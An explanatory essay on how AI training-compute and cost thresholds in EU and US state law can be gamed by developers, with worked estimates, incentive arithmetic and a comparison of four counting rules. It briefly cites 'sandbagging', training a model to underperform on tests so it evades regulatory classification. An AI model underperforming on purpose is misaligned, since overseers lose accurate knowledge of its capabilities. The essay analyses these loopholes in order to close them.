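# How AI training-cost and compute thresholds can be gamed, and how to count more robustly

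## What cost and compute thresholds measure

In AI regulation, a compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. Training is the process that gives a model its abilities. A cost threshold is based on the money spent on training instead, and some laws add a threshold based on the developer's yearly revenue. At the end of 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have compute thresholds in law.

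Developers do most of the counting themselves, so they can game a threshold. They can arrange the work, or interpret the definition of the work, so that the total falls below the threshold without making the model less powerful. How much they can lower the total depends first on what it includes.

### Operations and speed

A language model turns input text into output text using a very long list of numbers, called parameters. At the start of training, these numbers are useless. The computer takes a stretch of text, predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one), compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It does this over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding numbers with decimal points. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the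 total number of FLOP used in training.

This total is a number of operations, and is easily confused with a chip's speed, which manufacturers quote in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about ten thousand to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Large developers reach these totals in months by running tens of thousands of chips at once.

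### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers usually estimate training compute rather than count each operation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, divides the estimation methods into parameter-based and hardware-based.

The parameter-based method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

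The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds 4 more. The rule is an approximation that fits models in which every parameter is used to process every token. "Mixture of experts" models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so only the active parameters go into the formula.

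Meta published both inputs for Llama 3 405B, a language model it released in July 2024: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold but only a little over a third of the American one, so the model falls under only the European regime.

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

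training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It falls far short of 100 per cent, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. For Llama 3 405B, Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a processor with a peak of roughly 989 trillion FLOP per second, and utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. Taking 40 per cent:

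(30.8 million × 3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The second answer is about 15 per cent higher than the first. That difference matters little for Llama, but it could determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it. Utilisation is the input that most needs checking, because leaving it out gives about 1.1 × 10^26 for the same run, which would put Llama over the American threshold.

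### From compute to cost

Once a developer knows its chip-hours, the usual "training cost" is one multiplication away:

cost ≈ chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Llama's 30.8 million chip-hours come to about $62 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, and about $92 million at $3. A cost figure therefore depends on a judgement about price as well as the amount of compute. A company that rents its chips can use the rent, while one that owns them may spread the purchase price over their working life and add electricity, which will give a different cost for the same run.

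The formula also omits the salaries of the people who designed the model and the cost of data, which can include licences and payments to people who write and grade examples. It counts only the chip-hours entered into it, so it leaves out experiments and failed runs unless the person doing the calculation includes them. The result can be an accurate price for that machine time and still be a small part of what the company spent to be able to build the model.

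### Why compute

The case for using training compute as an indirect measure of risk depends as much on timing as on accuracy. Heim and Koessler made this case in 2024, when the first thresholds were new. They started from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, partly because they are more useful to someone planning a cyberattack and partly because more people will come to rely on them.

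Each link in that chain is only a tendency. Heim and Koessler called compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for the risk of large-scale harm, and they granted that other measures track risk better. But nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, or count its users before its release. A developer can roughly estimate the compute for a large training run before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. In 2025, Erben and colleagues similarly called compute the best available proxy before deployment, even though its link with capability had weakened.

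Outsiders can also partly check compute. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, so it can confirm a declared total without seeing the customer's code or data. This works less well when the developer owns the data centre.

Thresholds are also meant to spare small firms. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100 hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour, so no university group would reach that level by accident. The California Legislature wrote this aim into the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which describe tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In a later finding, the legislature concedes that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need another law.

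Heim and Koessler also list as an advantage that training compute is "relatively robust to circumvention", because a developer who trains with less compute will generally get a weaker, less worrying model. This argument holds for a developer who really does use less compute, but not for one who uses the same compute and reports less of it by leaving out a stage of the work or an earlier model. Heim also co-authored a 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, whose summary does not include resistance to circumvention among the advantages of compute thresholds. The four it lists are that they track capability, give a figure before deployment, allow outside verification and follow cost.

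Both works recommend a modest use for the number. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use it as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, with capability tests and risk assessments then determining what the developer must do. They were answering, among others, the researcher Sara Hooker, who had questioned compute as a measure of risk and warned that fixed thresholds could soon be obsolete. Erben and colleagues suggested setting the threshold to capture the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

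### The thresholds at the end of 2026

| Law | Compute line | Revenue line | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Above the revenue line: published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | Since January 2026 |
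| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Above the revenue line: also a disclosure statement filed with the state | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours. Above the revenue line: also a yearly independent audit from 2028 | From January 1, 2027 |

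The European threshold has a different legal effect from the American ones. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision, regardless of the compute count, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. A European developer that gets its total down to 9.9 × 10^24 therefore avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still classify its model as having systemic risk.

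The three state laws contain no such power. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one that is broadly trained and adaptable) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It has no other test, so a developer whose total is 9.9 × 10^25 falls outside the law. The law also covers a person who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, so a developer's duties can begin before training is finished. The developer must add the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training on an existing model) to that of the original run.

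New York and Illinois adopted this wording almost unchanged. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the same two numbers, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also contains both numbers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed that law on July 6, 2026, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the enacted version closely tracks the California and New York thresholds.

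The revenue threshold measures the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates (companies under the same control) in the previous calendar year, not their spending. A young company could raise several billion dollars from investors, spend most of it on one enormous training run, and still have too little revenue to trigger the heavier duties. It would have to produce the transparency report and the incident reports, but not the safety framework.

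The EU also has a lower threshold. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Providers of such models must meet documentation and transparency requirements. Heavier duties start at 10^25 FLOP.

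The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is becoming outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues had in mind. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The EU revised the AI Act in July 2026, but the amendments published by the Council of the EU (2026) skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so the threshold is unchanged. Since August 2, the threshold has been backed by penalties. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million and restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI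 models, block market access*.

In California a state department reviews the definitions every year, but according to the National Law Review it can only recommend changes.

### Two earlier American tests

The American figure predates all the state laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about any model, finished or planned, that used more than 10^26 operations in training. According to Heim and Koessler, companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its parameters) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Training compute was growing about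 fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that pace, it would take only about 20 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, also had a cost test. It covered a model if training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. One of his objections was that a test of size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

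The bill's cost test priced computing power at the average market rate for cloud computing at the start of training, regardless of what the developer had actually paid. A company with its own chips or a generous discount from a cloud partner therefore could not have used its lower private price to get under the threshold. But the market rate was to be "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which left the developer some discretion. The test covered only computing power, so it excluded salaries and data.

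A model had to pass both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered, so a fall in prices would have taken some models outside the law. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 70 million H100 hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so it costs $100 million when an hour costs about $1.42. At any lower price, a model could pass 10^26 and remain outside the law. A state agency was to set the compute threshold from 2027, but the statute fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, which could only rise with inflation. For fine-tuning, the compute threshold would in practice have decided nearly every case, because 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million H100 hours, which exceed the $10 million cost threshold at any price above 47 cents an hour.

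New York's RAISE Act originally included a $100 million compute-cost threshold. Lawmakers removed it when they aligned the act with California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. None of the four laws in the table now sets a fixed training-cost threshold. An annex to the EU AI Act still lists estimated training cost among the indicators the Commission may consider when deciding whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

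## Why a threshold gives developers a reason to shrink the count

Suppose a developer plans a model that will take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 10 per cent over the European threshold. The developer could end up reporting less than 10^25 FLOP in four ways.

A developer might find a way to train more efficiently. If cleaner training text gives it an equally good model for 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the count falls because training took less computation. The developer now has lighter duties for an equally capable model, which is a weakness of compute as a measure of risk, but the count is correct.

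The developer might do the whole run and then choose the lower of two lawful estimates. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, a developer may use either the hardware-based or the parameter-based method, provided the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. For Llama 3 405B, the hardware method gave a total about 15 per cent higher than the parameter method. With the same gap here, the hardware method gives 1.1 × 10^25 and the parameter method gives 9.5 × 10^24, so the developer uses the parameter method.

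A developer might practice avoision, which means obeying the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. It uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that it never releases, then 5 × 10^24 to train a second model on the first one's outputs (a technique called distillation). If the law counts only the second model's own training, the developer can lawfully report 5 × 10^24, although it has used the full 1.1 × 10^25 it planned.

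Or it might lie, by doing the full run and writing 9 × 10^24 in its records.

An outsider sees a total below 10^25 whether the developer reported a false figure or used a lawful reading of the definition that lowers the count. An auditor with access to the chip records can expose a false figure, but can do nothing about a lawful reading until someone tightens the definition.

### The argument in steps

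The case for expecting developers to push their totals down has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Legal duties begin at a line, and they cost something.
2. The developer does the counting.
3. The definition of what counts leaves room for choice.
4. Counting narrowly costs less than complying, and less than building a weaker model.
5. So reported totals will tend to drift below the line.

A threshold gives developers a reason to shrink the count because crossing it triggers a whole set of duties at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as "a simple decision rule" under which those who pass a value get more scrutiny than those who do not. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 can escape all of those duties by removing a tenth of its total. If the duties grew gradually with compute, the developer would gain little by removing that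 tenth.

Developers count their own training compute. Under the EU procedure, as described in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a developer estimates its total before a large training run and notifies the Commission if the estimate passes the threshold. A developer that concludes it is below the threshold has nothing to report, so the Commission's AI Office will see its figure only if it asks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveyed compute rules in several jurisdictions and found that none had an independent technical way to verify reported compute or to confirm that developers had disclosed all the relevant runs.

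The definitions also leave developers room to choose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill many gaps in the AI Act, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. One large open question is whether the Act covers models that a company never releases to the public. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may, but a company that keeps its strongest model for internal use would prefer the opposite reading.

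*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) concludes from similar premises that developers "can find creative ways to game the count" when they gain by making a model look cheap. Whether they gain depends on the fourth premise, which can be checked with arithmetic.

### When narrowing the count pays

Narrowing the count makes financial sense for a developer if:

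N + p × F < C

Here N is the cost of narrowing (lawyers, extra engineering, any loss in the model's quality), p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, and C is the cost of complying. If the developer's alternative to narrowing is to build a weaker model under the threshold, C is instead the profit it would give up.

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives an early estimate of C. For a model at 10^25 FLOP, it allows for five extra staff for four months, about €138,000 for outside evaluators and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total is roughly €1 million, or 0.42 per cent of a €234 million investment. At 10^26 FLOP the share falls to 0.07 per cent, because the investment grows more than eightfold while the compliance cost rises by less than half. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and was working from a draft of the Act,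 but it used deliberately high assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries.

For model providers, the European maximum for F is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported. The table assumes that narrowing costs €200,000 and that any penalty is the maximum. The cost of delay in its last row is also invented.

| Developer | Cost of complying (C) | Largest fine (F) | Narrowing pays if p is below |
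|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | €1 million | €15 million | 5.3% |
| Firm with €10 billion turnover | €1 million | €300 million | 0.27% |
| Same large firm, if complying also delays a release at a cost of €50 million | €51 million | €300 million | 17% |

If compliance involves only paperwork and testing, taking the risk makes sense for the large firm only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is under about one in 375. If compliance also delays a release, the risk may be worth taking at much higher odds of a penalty, because a developer in a close race may care far more about losing two months than about paying evaluators.

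American penalties are much smaller. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) gives a cap of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. If compliance there also cost $1 million and narrowing the count cost $200,000, a developer facing a single California penalty would expect to save money by narrowing the count unless the chance of that penalty was at least 80 per cent. Several violations at once would raise the total penalty.

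The chance of a penalty also depends on the method. A developer that falsifies its records risks the full fine if anyone finds out. One that picks the lower of two permitted estimates risks almost nothing, even if the regulator knows what it did, so its inequality reduces to N < C. With avoision, p is the chance that a regulator notices the arrangement and a court then rejects the developer's reading of the law. On money alone, developers therefore have the most reason to shrink the count where the definition is loosest.

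European regulators have few people to notice an undercount. The model evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists the subjects of the requests as cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and does not mention compute totals. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which may raise p more than the requests do, since engineers who worked on a training run know roughly how big it was.

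### Goodhart's law

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

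Researchers worked out the link between training compute and capability largely from models whose developers had no legal reason to hide compute. Once legal duties depend on total training compute, developers have a reason to hide some of it, and the old relationship may not hold for the figures they report.

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's four versions of Goodhart's law. In the "regressional" version, a measure falls short because it never matched the goal exactly. For example, some models below 10^25 FLOP will be more dangerous than some above it even if every developer counts honestly. In the "adversarial" version, somebody games the measure. A regulator can allow for ordinary imprecision by setting the threshold lower, but gaming gets worse as more depends on the number.

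How badly the measure fails depends on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law* treats a measure as the sum of the true goal and a discrepancy. Pressure on the measure does little harm if the discrepancies follow a bell curve, but if a few of them are enormous compared with the variation in the goal, the measure and the goal can even move in opposite directions among the top scores. The same reasoning applies near a threshold, where developers want a low score instead of a high one. A compute total is still informative when two estimation methods differ by 15 per cent. But leaving out an entire earlier model could cut the total by a factor of ten, and a low figure would then be very weak evidence of what the model can do.

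### Three tiers of avoision

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) tried to list the ways to game the EU AI Act. They included only tactics that complied with the letter of the Act, went against its intent and made economic sense, and they sorted them into three tiers: scope, exemptions and categories.

A firm can try to avoid a law altogether by staying outside its scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce similar crops that did not legally count as "genetically modified". Similarly, an AI firm could run its system abroad, have a person there make the final decision, and argue that only a human decision had reached Europe. The risk might hardly change, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice.

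Other firms may accept that the law applies but claim an exemption, much as Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The AI Act exempts models made solely for research and waives some duties for open-source models. A firm could therefore describe commercial work as research, or openly release a model that almost nobody else can afford to run. The open-source waiver excludes models with systemic risk, so an open-source developer that gets its count below 10^25 may also avoid some of the ordinary documentation duties.

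Gaming a compute count is a way of gaming categories, in which a firm stays within the law but aims for a more lightly regulated class. Chrysler did this when it designed a 2001 vehicle to qualify as a "light truck" under American environmental rules and avoid the stricter rules for passenger cars. Yew and colleagues call the AI version "FLOP-gaming". Their examples are building small models that match larger ones, distilling a model above the threshold into one below it, and spreading training over so many devices that the developer can plausibly claim not to know the total.

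A developer determined to avoid the systemic-risk class might have to hide its model's abilities too, since the Commission can place a capable model in that class regardless of its compute. Yew and colleagues describe how a developer could do this by reporting only the benchmarks on which the model looks weak, or by "sandbagging", which means training the model to underperform on tests.

Their list is too broad in one respect. A small model that really took less compute is efficient, whatever its developer's motive, and calling it avoision blurs the difference between using less compute and counting less of it. They acknowledge that loopholes sometimes lead to socially useful innovation.

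Yew and colleagues' figures for the motive are weaker than their taxonomy. They say compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and can raise development costs by up to 17 per cent. The 17 per cent comes from a study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) had already objected to a similar use of its numbers. The percentage applies only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students, and only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. The €400,000 is probably the sum of two CEPS estimates, one for setting up a quality management system and one for a year's maintenance. Neither figure measures the cost of crossing a compute threshold. Yew and colleagues also cite fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of revenue, which is more than double the maximum for model providers.

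### Where the argument is weak

The incentive is strongest for developers close to a threshold. Under other laws, companies bunch just below size limits, and the AI developers to watch are likewise those whose honest total would be slightly too high. A developer far above the threshold would need to drop whole stages or whole models from the count. Meta, for example, would have had to leave out nearly three-quarters of the compute for Llama 3 405B to get it below the European threshold, and switching estimation methods would not lower the count that much.

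Complying may also be a small burden for the leading companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the American state bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does. A company that would publish a safety framework anyway gains almost nothing by escaping a duty to publish one. The European requirements go further, but Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged even the most intensive parts of that draft mostly feasible for big companies. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Instead of shrinking the count, a developer above the European threshold can also accept it and argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

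Large developers risk more than the fine. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, and a company that sells itself as trustworthy would suffer if its own staff exposed a false total. Some developers even want stricter thresholds. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for a lower one. A developer might do so because it believes in the rule or because the rule would burden its rivals, but either way it is not behaving as the simple argument predicts.

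A low figure is poor evidence of avoision unless something else points to the law as the reason, because companies also have commercial motives for the figures they report. A company that wants to look efficient will quote the lowest defensible figure whether or not a law depends on it. Casper and colleagues' main example, the $6 million widely quoted for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, shows how much a narrow count can leave out, but it does not show anyone dodging a legal threshold. A company raising money may instead prefer to boast about the size of its training runs, and will then find it awkward to tell a regulator that they were small.

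There is little evidence that developers have shrunk their counts to stay under a threshold. Yew and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was "little documentation of avoision in the wild" under the AI Act, so they used examples involving whales and light trucks instead. At the time, the Act's main duties for model developers had not yet begun.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) offers a first look at how developers have behaved since then. It covers more than five million records on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, of which just over 1,500 mention the Act. Some model descriptions claim that the Act does not apply because the model is not general-purpose. A developer could make that claim to dodge the law, but it can also be true. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the general-purpose threshold, that can only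 transcribe speech and so falls outside the definition.

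## Which development activities are counted

Before a developer trains the model it will release, it has usually trained many smaller models, abandoned some of them, and used other models to clean or write the training text. This work runs on the same chips as the final training run, which produces the released model's weights. A developer that wants to report a lower total can start by checking how much of this work it has to count.

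Four rules differ on which development activities to count. The oldest is in a 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The European Commission set out its own list in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines. Erben and colleagues proposed a test based on two questions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier proposed the broadest rule. Under their first principle, a developer counts everything it spends on work leading up to the final system.

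| Rule | What the developer counts | What it may leave out | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operations that train the final model | Recomputation; discarded versions and branches | Synthetic data; separate experiments |
| European Commission | All compute that contributed to the model's capabilities | Public synthetic data; tests; research that only taught people something; training of teacher and reward models; recomputation | Discarded branches; data filtering |
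| Erben and colleagues | Compute that updates the final parameters, or makes training inputs that depend on the model's current state | Data preprocessing; reusable synthetic data; discarded branches; failed experiments | Training with several interacting models |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything upstream of the final system | None of the activities in the ledger below | How to divide research that several models share |

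### Experiments and abandoned runs

A large training run is too expensive to repeat, so developers first train small models to decide, for example, which mix of text to use and how much to adjust the parameters at each step. They usually copy none of the small models' parameters into the final model, which benefits only from what the developers learned. The European Commission therefore lets developers exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for exploratory research that leads to more efficient training.

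This exemption no longer applies if engineers start the final run from an experimental model's weights. They then have to count the compute that trained that model.

The exemption may also go further than the AI Act allows. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the cumulative total includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". An experiment to find the best settings for a particular model seems to fit that description. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, so the court could still decide that a developer should have counted such experiments.

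Some abandoned work is much closer to the final model. Halfway through a run, engineers may copy the partly trained model, train each copy on different text, and keep whichever does best. The model's errors may also rise suddenly, in which case engineers return to an earlier saved copy and discard several days of training.

The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare discarded branches to the insights from earlier research that go into every new model.

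The European Commission did not mention discarded branches in its annex, and a developer could argue for or against counting them. Engineers who compare two branches and pick one have learned something, which suggests that the other branch falls under the exemption for human lessons. But in one of the Commission's examples, a developer generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10. It must count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. A developer that trains four branches and keeps the best one is in much the same position, especially if software makes the choice and no human learns anything.

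The count can also depend on what the developer does with its branches after training them. Suppose it uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a shared first stage and 0.5 × 10^24 on each of four branches. If it averages the four branches' parameters into one model, Erben and colleagues' rule would count the shared stage once and add all four branches, for a total of 7 × 10^24. If it keeps one branch and deletes the other three, the rule would count only 5.5 × 10^24, even though the developer used the same amount of compute.

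### Making the training data

Developers collect far more text than they use, and they often run a model over it to score each page for quality. Scoring takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a model with a billion parameters needs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to read 15 trillion tokens, or 0.3 per cent of the European threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters would need 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP for the same text, or about a fifth of the threshold.

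Erben and colleagues do not count data preprocessing, which would include filtering. The European Commission did not mention filtering specifically, but its general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and good filtering contributes to them.

The rules differ more sharply on synthetic data, which a model generates. Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative total, so the European Commission tells developers to count the compute they use to generate the data, including samples they discard, unless the data is publicly accessible.

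Counting discarded samples can greatly increase the total. Suppose the model that generates the data is the same size as the model trained on it. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it once takes 6. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, more than three times the compute used to train on it.

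The Commission exempts public data because developers may be unable to tell synthetic text from other text on the internet. This makes sense for a developer that downloads a dataset of unknown origin, but less so for one that generates the data itself, knows how much compute it took, and then publishes it. On the annex's wording, publishing the data removes all of that compute from the count, though it also helps the developer's rivals, who can train on the data too. Limiting the exemption to data that somebody else generated would keep that compute in the count.

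Discarded samples count, but a failed experiment in generating data does not. A developer that generates ten batches and uses one could therefore avoid counting the other nine by describing them as failed experiments rather than discarded samples. A regulator could prevent this by requiring developers to count every batch they generated while trying to build the same dataset.

Erben and colleagues would exclude most synthetic data from the count. Under their approach, a developer counts a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. Generating ordinary synthetic text meets neither condition, because another developer could train a different model on that text.

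They argue that the rules should not favour companies that buy synthetic data over companies that make it themselves. They point out that an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so their recommendation is hard to reconcile with the Act.

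Erben and colleagues do count one important kind of generated data, the kind that is valuable mainly to the model in its current state. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to work out each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the moves because they were valuable mainly to the version of the program that had just played them. The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning in language models, where a model tries a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed.

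Developers could still lower their count under this test by rearranging the work. Erben and colleagues apply the test to Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Before one round of training, an existing version of the model and several outside models generated answers to a set of prompts. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate those answers because they treat the answers as reusable. A developer could therefore use a frozen copy of its model to generate a large stock of text in advance and count none of that compute. It would have to count all the compute if it generated similar text in small rounds, using the latest version of the model each time.

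Erben and colleagues call their approach "inclusion by default", but the rule is fairly narrow. Work is counted by default if it updates the final parameters or is closely tied to those updates. Most work outside the training loop is excluded by default.

### Training, post-training and testing

Under all four rules, developers count pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The only real complication is recomputation. Training uses intermediate results from processing the text to correct the model's parameters. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them adds about 2 operations per parameter for each token to the usual 6, an increase of about a third.

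The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission both rightly exclude recomputation, because it saves memory without making the model more capable. If it were counted, two developers could train equally capable models and report different totals because one had chips with less memory. However, a developer that calculates its total from raw chip activity has to subtract the repeated operations, and an auditor should check that subtraction.

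Post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pre-training) used to add little to total training compute. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3 405B used about 1 per cent as much compute as its pre-training. They estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

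Developers have to count these updates because they change the parameters of the released model. The European Commission makes exceptions for training reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and for training the teacher models used in distillation. The exceptions don't mention the compute used to run these models. Under the Commission's general rule, a developer should probably count that compute if the grades or outputs help train the new model.

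Tests are easier to exclude because measuring a model does not improve it. The Commission leaves out "purely diagnostic processes" such as evaluations and red-teaming. Counting them would also give developers a reason to test less, a concern that applies to other safety work too. Tests are harder to classify when their results go back into training. If red-teamers generate thousands of attacks and the developer trains the model to resist them, the attacks become training data, and generating them is no longer purely diagnostic.

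### One ledger under four rules

Suppose a developer records the following compute for one model, in units of 10^24 FLOP. These figures are invented and leave out recomputation and testing. The European threshold is 10 in these units.

| Activity | Compute used | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
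| Post-training | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Synthetic data | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Discarded branches | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiments | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | **14.5** | **8** | **9.5** | **8** | **14.5** |
| Over the threshold? | | No | No | No | Yes |

The developer did the same work in every column, but the total ranges from 0.8 × 10^25 to 1.45 × 10^25. Whether the model crosses the threshold therefore depends only on the counting rule.

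The Frontier Model Forum did not address synthetic data or separate experiments, so its total depends on whether a developer counts them. The table leaves both out, on the assumption that a developer would too. If the developer included the synthetic data, the total would be 0.95 × 10^25.

The European Commission's total is the only one with legal consequences, but it is the least stable. It is 0.95 × 10^25 if the synthetic data is private and discarded branches do not count. Counting the branches raises it to 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. If the branches do not count and the developer publishes its synthetic data, the total drops to 0.8 × 10^25.

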